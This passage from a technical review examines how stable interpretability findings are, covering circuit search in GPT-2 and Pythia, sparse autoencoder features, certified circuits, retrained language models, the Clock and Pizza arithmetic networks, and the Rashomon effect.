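Wu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 examples per task they drew four subsets of 1,000, searched for a circuit in each, and computed the Jaccard similarity of all six pairs. They did this separately for each prompt template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for different words. CEAP's circuits were at least as similar to one another as EAP-IG's, but not consistently more faithful. Because the template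 stayed the same, the improvement in similarity mostly reflects less estimation noise.

### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues then used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples from a mixture of templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, because it would also reduce the overlap within each group.

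In the greater-than task, however, the templates differed in the tens digit of the starting year, and most of the circuits changed gradually from one template to the next.

Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 712 edges for a sentence beginning "The senators like to watch television shows" and one of 754 edges for a different template, "The teachers the parent". The circuits shared about 164 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.126. With the senators circuit, the model gave the wrong verb form more probability than the right one on the teachers prompt (the right form's probability minus the wrong form's fell from 0.120 to −0.224). Despite the low overlap, the teachers circuit kept much of the model's preference for the right form on the senators prompt (0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model).

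Faithfulness on a single prompt can be misleading, because the formula divides by the full model's change between the corrupted and clean prompts. If that change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit's faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues traced most of their extreme scores to small denominators. They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing.

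They also asked whether simpler models would use one circuit for every template. They examined code-writing models that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero, as well as ordinary dense ones. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. The average similarity between circuits from different templates was 0.31 to 0.34 in the main series of sparse models, lower than in the dense models (0.37 to 0.38). This similarity rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but circuits for different tasks also became more similar, so the sparser models may simply have reused more of their parts across tasks.

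These findings do not necessarily contradict the mild effect of paraphrasing in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges, and an average over many sentence patterns can be stable even if each pattern uses a different circuit. They also left subject-verb agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues found two separate groups, out of the paraphrasing test. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite an earlier version of Méloux and colleagues' work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

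Neither study gives the overall share of variation between circuits that comes from noise rather than from real differences between prompts. Resampling within a template mainly measures noise, and CEAP shows that a better score can remove some of it. The gap between the two groups of templates is mostly real, so a larger sample would not close it. To compare the two effects, researchers could fix the circuit size and report the average similarity between resamples of one template alongside the average similarity between templates.

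### Stability depends on the unit

A circuit can look stable or unstable depending on whether researchers compare edges, whole components or something they build from them. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) built circuits in Gemma-2-2B to change the model's behaviour. The edges connect SAE features in different layers that are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions, so they differ from the edges that EAP-IG scores. For each layer, the researchers averaged the directions of the circuit's features into a steering vector, which they added to the model's activations to weaken or strengthen a behaviour.

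They redrew the example prompts twice for each of two behaviours, toxic writing and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

| | Edge Jaccard | Feature Jaccard | Steering-vector cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.898 |
| Sycophancy | 0.579 | 0.622 | 0.969 |

Part of the gap between edges and vectors arises because their similarity is measured differently. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their features, so the two toxicity circuits share about 93% of their features and the two sycophancy circuits about 77%. If all the features were perpendicular, the cosine between the average vectors would equal this fraction. For toxicity, the actual cosine is slightly lower, so the vectors are no more stable than expected from the shared features. For sycophancy, it is much higher, which suggests that the features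 that changed were replaced by others pointing in similar directions.

Two redraws are very few, and another test by Saadatinia and colleagues was less reassuring. They kept the sycophantic prompts but drew new contrasting prompts from the same source. The new circuit had an edge similarity of only 0.20 and a cosine of 0.45 with the original, and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. When they used unrelated text as the contrast, no edges matched and steering had no effect. For toxicity, unrelated text also changed most of the edges, but steering still worked.

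In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) compared units of different sizes in ESM-3, a language model trained on proteins instead of text. The model had to fill in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in the protein, sometimes with small differences. The researchers searched for the circuit for this task five times with different samples of proteins, scoring components rather than edges.

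| Unit | Found in any search | Found in at least four of five | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 180 | 149 | 83% |
| MLPs | 47 | 45 | 96% |
| Neurons inside the MLPs | 9,461 | 3,394 | 36% |

The agreement on MLPs means little, because the circuit included most of the MLPs in the model. The agreement on heads is better evidence, since each search chose only about 158 of 1,152. The figure for neurons understates the agreement, because its denominator includes every neuron that any search selected. One search kept about 2.8% of the neurons in each layer, or roughly 5,500 in total, and the number that recurred in at least four searches was about 60% of that.

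Neurons were still clearly less stable than heads, and in a related model, ESM-C, only 18% of neurons recurred. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that some neurons matter only for particular proteins, and that keeping a fixed percentage in every layer adds noise. They based their interpretation on the heads and neurons that recurred, which makes the description easier to reproduce but leaves out neurons that the model uses only for certain proteins.

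### What a stability certificate promises

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the examples will not reverse a decision about which parts belong in a circuit. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p, and search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their experiments), and record how often each part appears in the circuit.
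3. Certify a part as "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and as "out" if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the final circuit.

Suppose someone then adds, removes or replaces up to r examples. With probability at least p^r, the random deletions remove all the edited examples, and the search receives the same data as it would have before. The edits can therefore change a part's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. A share that started above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, which gives

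$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

For image networks, the researchers used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which protects against one edit. In the worst case, a part with 95% of the votes would have 55% after one edit and 31% after two.

Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority vote for or against a part will not reverse, although they describe the certified circuit as staying unchanged. A part whose share of the votes fell to 55% would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold, so a new run could leave it out. The certificate also has a confidence level, 99.9% in their experiments, because they estimate the vote shares from a finite number of searches.

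They also certified EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small. The certified and ordinary EAP-IG circuits both answered every new prompt of the same kind correctly, but the certified circuits had 38 to 75% fewer edges. The guarantees covered 9 to 50 edits to a set of 100 prompts. To cover 50 edits, the researchers deleted each prompt with probability 0.99, leaving an average of one prompt per search. The 50-edit guarantee applies to the result of a vote among many such searches, which may differ from the circuit that one search on all 100 prompts would find.

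### Stable but incomplete

Abstaining makes a circuit more stable by removing the parts that vary, including some that the model may need. Suppose half the prompts follow one template and half another, and the model uses different edges for each. If each search sees only one prompt, an edge used for only one template will get about half the votes. The procedure will abstain on it, and the certified circuit will contain only the edges used for both templates. On image networks, many of the parts the procedure left out responded to things that tend to appear with the object, such as a wrist next to a watch. Removing these parts gives a cleaner account of how to recognise a watch, but the full network may still use them.

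A circuit can also be incomplete when the search finds the same one on every prompt. For example, a version of the capped model could compute 1.1a + b and limit the total to 1. Every search would rank A slightly above B, and a circuit containing only A would have a faithfulness of 1. That circuit would be stable but would omit B, which can produce the same output by itself. Someone relying on this circuit would expect disabling A in the full model to change the output, but it would not.

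Faithfulness tests miss this because they disable everything outside the circuit, including any backup. A completeness test would also disable parts of the circuit and check whether doing so affects the full model and the circuit in the same way. The number of combinations to try doubles with each additional part, and Wu and colleagues consider the test computationally intractable. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

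## Language models trained again from a different seed

The closest counterpart to the genomic experiments is to train a language model again with the same design and data but a different seed. This takes far more computation than repeating an analysis, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

### Ten runs of each Pythia model

For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained each of five sizes of the Pythia language model (14 million to 410 million parameters) nine more times, making ten runs per size with the originals. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the documents were arranged into training sequences, so the runs can't show which matters more.

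Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across the ten runs of each size, except for two of the 410M runs, whose training loss had spiked. The individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here, p_o is the share of questions that two runs answer identically, and p_e is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. With four equally popular options, p_e is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

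Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, around training step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models could barely do the tasks. The researchers suspect that all the runs started with the same wrong default answers.

They also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The results were similar for every seed. But these classifiers can work no matter which neurons carry the information, so two runs could still be organised very differently inside.

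### Models that improve while moving apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size and compared their full predictions instead of their answers. If one run gives the next word a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, both would pick it, but their predictions differ. The researchers measured such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 4,662 positions in held-out text. They found four phases:

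| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Predictions are still close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is overall |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use the context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | To use more distant context |

The models' predictions improved on average throughout, even while the runs were becoming less alike. This can happen if the runs learn things in different orders. For example, if one run has learned to predict verbs well and another has learned nouns, both have improved but are less alike than before.

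The smallest models differed about as much after training as before. At every size, runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", and least on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less after training than before. The 410M figures include one of the two runs with loss spikes, so runs of that size without spikes may agree somewhat more.

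An average over ordinary text can also hide differences that appear only on unusual text. In an early example, McCoy and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT repeatedly on one task. The copies had nearly equal test scores but generalised differently to other sentences. Models 1 and 2 in the example with motifs A and B differ in the same way.

### Neurons shared by five GPT-2 models

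Similar behaviour could come from similar parts. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for the same neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. For each neuron i in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer:

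$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The figure was similar for Pythia 160M and about 4.2% for GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had a clear role. Some responded to a particular letter or to a comma just before the current token, and others to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that disabling them makes predictions markedly worse.

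The models may have more of their workings in common than the 1 to 5% figures suggest. Suppose one model has four independent neurons, and another carries the same four signals but spreads each equally over four neurons. Each correlation between a neuron in one model and a neuron in the other would be 0.5 or −0.5, and the excess would be lower still, so no neuron would count as universal even though both models hold the same information. The features of two SAEs can fail to match for the same reason when both SAEs cover the same plane. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

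### Attention heads that move

Attention heads are easier to compare between runs because each head assigns weights to the tokens of the prompt, which is the same for every run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small model designs 50 times each and two versions of GPT-2 small five times each. They scored each head by the cosine similarity between its attention weights and those of the best-matching head in the same layer of another run, then averaged over the runs.

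Heads in the middle layers were the least reproducible. In one eight-layer model, the average reproducibility score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and the drop was larger in deeper models. Replacing Adam, the standard training algorithm, with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the heads of the deeper models clearly more reproducible. The quality of their predictions stayed almost the same, so the test score did not reflect the improvement, as with the Fourier penalty on genomic networks.

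However, a high cosine is easy to reach. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often put most of their attention on the first token. If two heads both give it 80% and give the other 20% to different tokens, their weights, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), have a cosine of 0.94 even though the rest of their attention doesn't overlap.

The matching may also partly cause the dip in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers closely resemble the other heads in their layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head that resembles all the others in its layer will have a good match in any run. A fairer score would subtract the similarity to a randomly chosen head from the same layer.

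They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, which would make sense if the outputs of different heads can add up to the same total. But they used a different measure for the residual stream, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) tracks the positions of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The researchers trained a model with 144 heads three times. The layers began with the same random weights each time, but the token embeddings, the data order and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) were different. The three models had no induction heads in the same positions (a Jaccard similarity of 0). When the layers started with the weights of a model already trained on English, the similarity was 0.83 to 0.87, and the shared heads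 were exactly those of the earlier model.

The same function can develop in different parts of a model, even when training starts from the same weights. When the starting weights also differ, a head's number within its layer is as arbitrary as the number of an SAE feature. A description such as "an induction head in a middle layer" is therefore more likely to hold after retraining than "head 9 of layer 5", which applies only to one trained model.

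Runs look much more alike on coarser measures. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares which layers in a model resemble each other, and finds that this pattern had an average correlation above 0.99 across three seeds. But neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream in any model of this kind, so the patterns could match even if the individual heads did not. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports strikingly similar large-scale structure across four seeds, but the part of that structure that handles spacing developed differently in two of them.

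Training data can also make runs more similar. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar from 30 seeds. Models trained first on one part of the grammar ended up with more similar representations across seeds than models trained on all of it from the start.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Even if the parts differ, the steps of the computation might be the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* for Pythia models on the indirect-object task, in which the model has to choose the right name. They used EAP-IG to find circuits at many points during training.

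In Pythia 160M, one head learned to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up because other heads took over. The researchers then checked three steps of the algorithm they had worked out for the finished model. Early heads detect the repeated name, later heads use this to steer attention away from it, and the last heads favour the other name. For each step, they measured the damage from disabling the relevant heads as a share of the damage from disabling every head that could affect that step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed steady as individual heads changed roles, and it was also high in larger Pythia models.

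This is good evidence that the algorithm stays the same while the components implementing it change, but Tigges and colleagues did not compare seeds. Each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before, so switching algorithms partway through a run is harder than learning a different one in a new run. Researchers could repeat the same three measurements on ten seeds using the PolyPythias runs.

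*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a way to compare the algorithms of two models without first describing either algorithm. Sun and Toneva make several variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then test whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and 1 if neither is closer more often than the other.

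They first tested the score on 600 small networks built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. The score distinguished the algorithms, averaging 0.43 between two that sort the list and 0.01 between one that sorts and one that counts. On the indirect-object task, the score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also concluded that the two families solve the task differently.

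GPT-2 and Pythia differ in design and training data as well as in seed, and any of these could lower the score. Applying the test to two Pythia models of the same size that differ only in seed would show how much the seed alone affects the score.

### Clock and Pizza

The clearest evidence for different algorithms comes from tiny networks that do arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. With 12 instead of 59, this is how hours add on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

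Some of the networks place the numbers around a circle and add the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Others use what they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

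$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees, and the correct answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

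In the last row the numbers lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum is. Pizza networks solve this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums. They are harder to tell apart than the models in the example of motifs A and B, which a sequence with only one motif would separate. No sum would separate these networks by their final answers alone, but their scores and gradients differ. The gradients for the two inputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in a typical Pizza network and 0.33 in a typical Clock network. Different gradients in equally accurate networks can therefore reflect different computations and not just noise.

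The algorithm a network learned depended more on its design than on its seed. Clock networks mostly appeared when the design gave attention a large role, and Pizza networks when it did not. How large that role had to be depended on the network's width. Zhong and colleagues say that the starting weights can also matter. Some networks combined the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions unexplained.

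*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that Clock and Pizza are fundamentally different. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the researchers' account, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that includes the answer, and the network finds the number where the groups overlap. A prime such as 59 allows no exact groups, so the networks use approximate ones. The researchers found neurons that fit this account in networks of many designs, depths and seeds.

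Both descriptions can be right. Two programs that search a maze in the same order may store their lists differently, and whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail "algorithm" includes. But the more abstract description predicts less. For example, it can't be used to predict that a Pizza network has lower confidence in its answer to 10 + 3 than to 7 + 6.

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices, both in permutation tasks and in addition. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained under identical conditions and found that the networks sorted the permutations into groups instead. McCracken and colleagues consider the 2023 proposal refuted by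 this finding. If they are right, the interpretation changed between the two studies, but the networks may have worked the same way in both.

### Many explanations of one network

Even a single network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values is consistent with the data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

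Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

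One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The later neurons have to fit the chosen reading, but often more than one reading fits.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this demanding causal test did not single out one algorithm.

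Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off at about four gates.

### Replies to the argument

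These counts overstate the disagreement in one respect. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and adding one unnecessary connection to a circuit makes it count as a different one, so many of the 85 circuits may be slight variations on each other. This overstatement does not apply to the 159 matches, which include two different algorithms.

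Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions from different basic quantities. The reply works for someone who wants to change one behaviour. It is less useful for predicting how the network will behave when a part fails, because explanations that agree about the intact network may predict different behaviour after the failure.

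Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough to identify the right explanation, because a completely different one may need only one more neuron. They suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving parts out. Sun and Toneva's less demanding method can show that two models work alike even if nobody can say which description of how they work is right.

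An obvious objection is that a network with two inputs and a handful of neurons is nothing like a language model. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined the same question in language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt asked about the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar, but the model can be made to name the main character, Simba, instead. For each of about ten such questions per model, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character, and tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

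Changing all 12 neurons flipped most of the models' answers, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Changing just a few of the 12 was often enough to flip an answer. Among the questions where changing all 12 flipped the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

This shows that more than one set of neurons can change the model's answer, but it is weak evidence that the model uses several algorithms, because the neurons' effects mostly added up. If each of the 12 neurons removed 30% of the model's preference for the right answer, any four would flip the answer, and the 12 would contain three separate sets of four with the same effect. Additive effects would also explain why separate sets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13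 when it was more sure), since a smaller preference takes fewer neurons to overturn.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, a group of 12 neurons passed the usual checks without explaining much. Setting them to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

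### How little is known about large models

Direct evidence about retraining large language models is very limited. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons in models of up to 355 million parameters, and Bali and colleagues matched heads in models of up to 124 million. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million because of the cost. They mention another team's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the checkpoints are not public, so outsiders can't look for circuits in them.

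Researchers who have retrained larger models have often compared only the scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. Its main experiments used one run per setting to save computation. Training first on artificial sequences seemed to harm the model's grammar slightly with one seed (−0.3 points) and to help with another (+0.9).

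The small models also don't show a clear trend to extrapolate from. Larger Pythia models agree more in their predictions, and Tigges and colleagues found that their circuits change less during training. But deeper models had less reproducible heads in the middle layers, and GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. A model a thousand times larger could be more consistent than these in its predictions but less consistent in which components produce them. To find out, a laboratory would have to train such a model twice and let researchers examine both versions.

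## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, researchers varied something while keeping accuracy about the same, or without altering the model at all, and the explanation changed.

| Case | Redrawn | Held equal | Unit compared | Measure | Known right answer? | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 DNA classifiers | Seed, activation function, batch normalisation, training variant | Data; AUROC of at least 0.97 | Letters in saliency maps | Signal-to-noise ratio | Yes, planted motifs | Exponential activation; choosing networks by consistency |
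| Transcription-factor models | Seed | Design, data; nearly equal accuracy | Letters in DeepSHAP maps | Continuous Jaccard similarity | Partly: simulations and ChIP-nexus peaks | Fourier penalty |
| DEGU | Seed | Design, data | Letters in DeepSHAP or saliency maps | Distance from the average map; spread between seeds | Not for the maps | Averaging, distillation |
| Height predictors | Training run, attribution method | Design, data | Genetic variants | Relative standard deviation | Planted and null variants, but not for stability | SmoothGrad |
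| Sparse autoencoders | The SAE's starting weights | Language model | Features | Share with a cosine of at least 0.7 | Only on artificial data | Pooling features, constraining dictionaries |
| Circuits | Example prompts, search settings | Language model | Edges | Jaccard similarity | No | Better edge scores, votes over many searches |
| Retrained language models | Starting weights, data order | Design, data; similar test scores | Predictions, neurons, attention heads | Kullback–Leibler divergence, correlation, cosine | No | AdamW, for attention heads |

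The model stayed fixed only in the SAE and circuit cases. In the other five, the researchers trained new models, so the computation itself may have changed.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The best-known numbers from these cases are a Jaccard similarity of 0.56 between circuits from resampled prompts, 42% of features shared by two SAEs, and 1.3% of neurons universal in GPT-2 medium. Ranking the cases by these numbers would be meaningless because each number depends on choices that differ from study to study.

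The share of features that count as stable depends partly on the cosine similarity required for a match. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised this threshold, the share fell for every SAE design they tested. The ranking of the designs stayed the same, so comparisons within one study can hold even when the percentages change.

The similarity expected by chance also differs. Two circuits of 712 and 754 edges, drawn at random from the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, would share about 17 edges and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.011. Wu and colleagues found a similarity of 0.126 between circuits of these sizes, which is low but eleven times the chance level. By contrast, two attention heads can have a cosine above 0.9 just because both put most of their attention on the first token.

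Disagreement also rises with the number of models compared. Suppose each copy of a network independently has a 10% chance of getting the direction of a variant's effect wrong. Two copies will disagree on 18% of variants, but five copies will be split on 41%. The 55% for the five copies of Basenji2 therefore can't be compared with a figure for pairs.

Measured similarity depends just as much on whether circuits are compared by their edges or their components. If two circuits have the same ten components and each keeps a random 20 of the 40 possible edges, they will share about ten edges, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. Measured by components, their similarity is 1.

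Some of the measures do not show whether models agree with each other. Majdandzic and colleagues compared each network's maps with the planted motifs, so two networks with the same signal-to-noise ratio could have false alarms in the same places or in completely different ones.

### Many equally good models

Statisticians knew about this problem long before these experiments. Breiman (2001) described how many different equations often have about the same minimum error, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and the first two had no variables in common. Breiman also trained a small neural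 network 100 times from random weights and found 32 distinct solutions, each giving a different picture of the data with about the same test error.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of good models as all those whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the best observed loss:

$$\{f : L(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(f^*)\}$$

Here f* is the best model found. If its loss is 0.200 and ε is 1%, every model with a loss up to 0.202 is in the set.

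For some simple kinds of model, such as decision trees, researchers can now list every equally accurate model, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025). With neural networks, they can only sample these models by training repeatedly, which yields the solutions that training tends to find. If training settles on motif A in 95% of runs and on motif B in 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will all settle on A. Ten matching maps are therefore weak evidence that no equally accurate model relies on B.

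Rudin attributes the effect to noise in the outcomes, and expects less of it where the input fully determines the answer, as in image recognition. But noise can't be the only cause, because the Clock and Pizza networks learned exact arithmetic, and the invented example with two motifs has no noise either. Rudin also counts natural language processing as noise-free, but many words can follow the same text, so next-word prediction is noisy by Rudin's definition.

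In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) look at the training procedure instead of the set of models. They call a procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on held-out data. This becomes a practical problem when the models behave differently elsewhere. They examined systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In all of them, a choice as arbitrary as the random seed could change a model's results on specially designed tests without changing its held-out accuracy.

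Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which relying on a misleading clue improves accuracy on the training data. If bound sequences in the training data happen to be richer in G and C, using that difference helps in every run, so all the networks will make similar mistakes on data without it. In the two-motif example, only some of the runs will fail on a sequence with motif A alone. Comparing runs can therefore expose underspecification, but it may miss a structural failure because all the runs can agree.

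Within a single model, too, many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and many circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique on a task if two different circuits each perform nearly as well as the full model, and strongly non-unique if the two also share few edges. This is close to the definition of the Rashomon set, with circuits in place of models.

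*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. This is a serious objection for a biologist who wants to use the network to learn about the cell. It matters less to someone who wants to understand a particular language model, because the other members of the set are not the model people are using.

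### Noise in the explanation

Two explanations may disagree because they are noisy, because they describe the same computation in different ways, or because they describe different computations, and each of these causes has its own test.

To test for noise, a researcher repeats the same procedure on the same model with fresh random choices, then does it again with larger samples. Suppose the researcher compares DeepSHAP maps of two networks, using n random shuffles of the sequence as references for each map. The average squared difference between the maps is

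$$D(n) = \Delta + \frac{c}{n}$$

where Δ is the difference that would remain with unlimited shuffles. If D is 0.10 with 10 shuffles and 0.04 with 40, then c is 0.8 and Δ is 0.02. Noise accounted for four-fifths of the difference between the maps with ten shuffles.

Computing a saliency map twice on one network gives the same map, so it has no noise of this kind. The false peaks in the DNA classifiers' maps are properties of each network's gradient, so repeating the calculation won't remove them, although they are often called noise.

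Méloux and colleagues distinguish between circuits that change across samples and circuits that no amount of data could single out. With enough prompts, the average edge scores stabilize and a search will return the same circuit every time, even if another circuit would be just as faithful. In GPT-2 small, the similarities between circuits from resampled prompts sometimes clustered around more than one value. This could mean that there were several distinct circuits, but a few edges close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

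### Two descriptions of one computation

Researchers can test whether two explanations describe the same computation in different terms by comparing the subspaces that their parts cover, or the effects of changing those parts. If the computation is the same, the subspaces or effects will match even though the individual parts do not.

Retrained SAEs are the clearest case. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lay in similar subspaces. They also trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on SAEs trained from other seeds.

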